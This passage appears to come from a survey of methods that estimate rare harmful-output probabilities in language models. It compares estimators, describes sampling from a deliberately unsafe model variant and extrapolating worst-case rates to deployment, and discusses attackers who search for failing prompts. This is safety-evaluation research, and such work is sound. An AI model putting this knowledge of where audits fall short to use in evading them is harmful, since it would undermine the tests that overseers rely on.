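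The best method depends on how much overestimates and underestimates each matter. When the two counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on the one- and four-layer networks and about as well on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety audit, recombining activations did better because it tended to overestimate. None of these methods gives an upper limit that holds with a stated probability.

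A failure defined by a single token is also very simple. Parulekar and Liu describe two other projects from 2026 that estimate the probability of rare events in complete answers. One uses a deliberately unsafe version of the model to produce harmful answers, then corrects for how much less likely the original model is to give them.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is about 1 in 9 million (e⁻¹⁶) among 100 queries and 1 in 3,000 (e⁻⁸) among 10,000. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows a hundredfold, so if this trend continues, the highest probability among a million queries will be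 e⁻⁴, or about 2%. The fit uses only the ten highest estimated probabilities, so it is sensitive to which queries were in the test. It also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

The sample-free estimates by Wu and colleagues for random networks also cover rare events. Wu and colleagues suggest that such methods could eventually make training more efficient when rare events dominate the loss, but nobody has shown that this works for trained language models.

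A very low failure rate would help against some attackers. If an attack makes every failing request at most a million times as common, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ rises to at most 0.1%, while an upper limit of 0.03%, obtained from 10,000 tests without a failure, becomes useless. But an attacker who can search for failing requests directly is not restricted to any such factor, so only a proof that no failing request exists would limit the failure rate.
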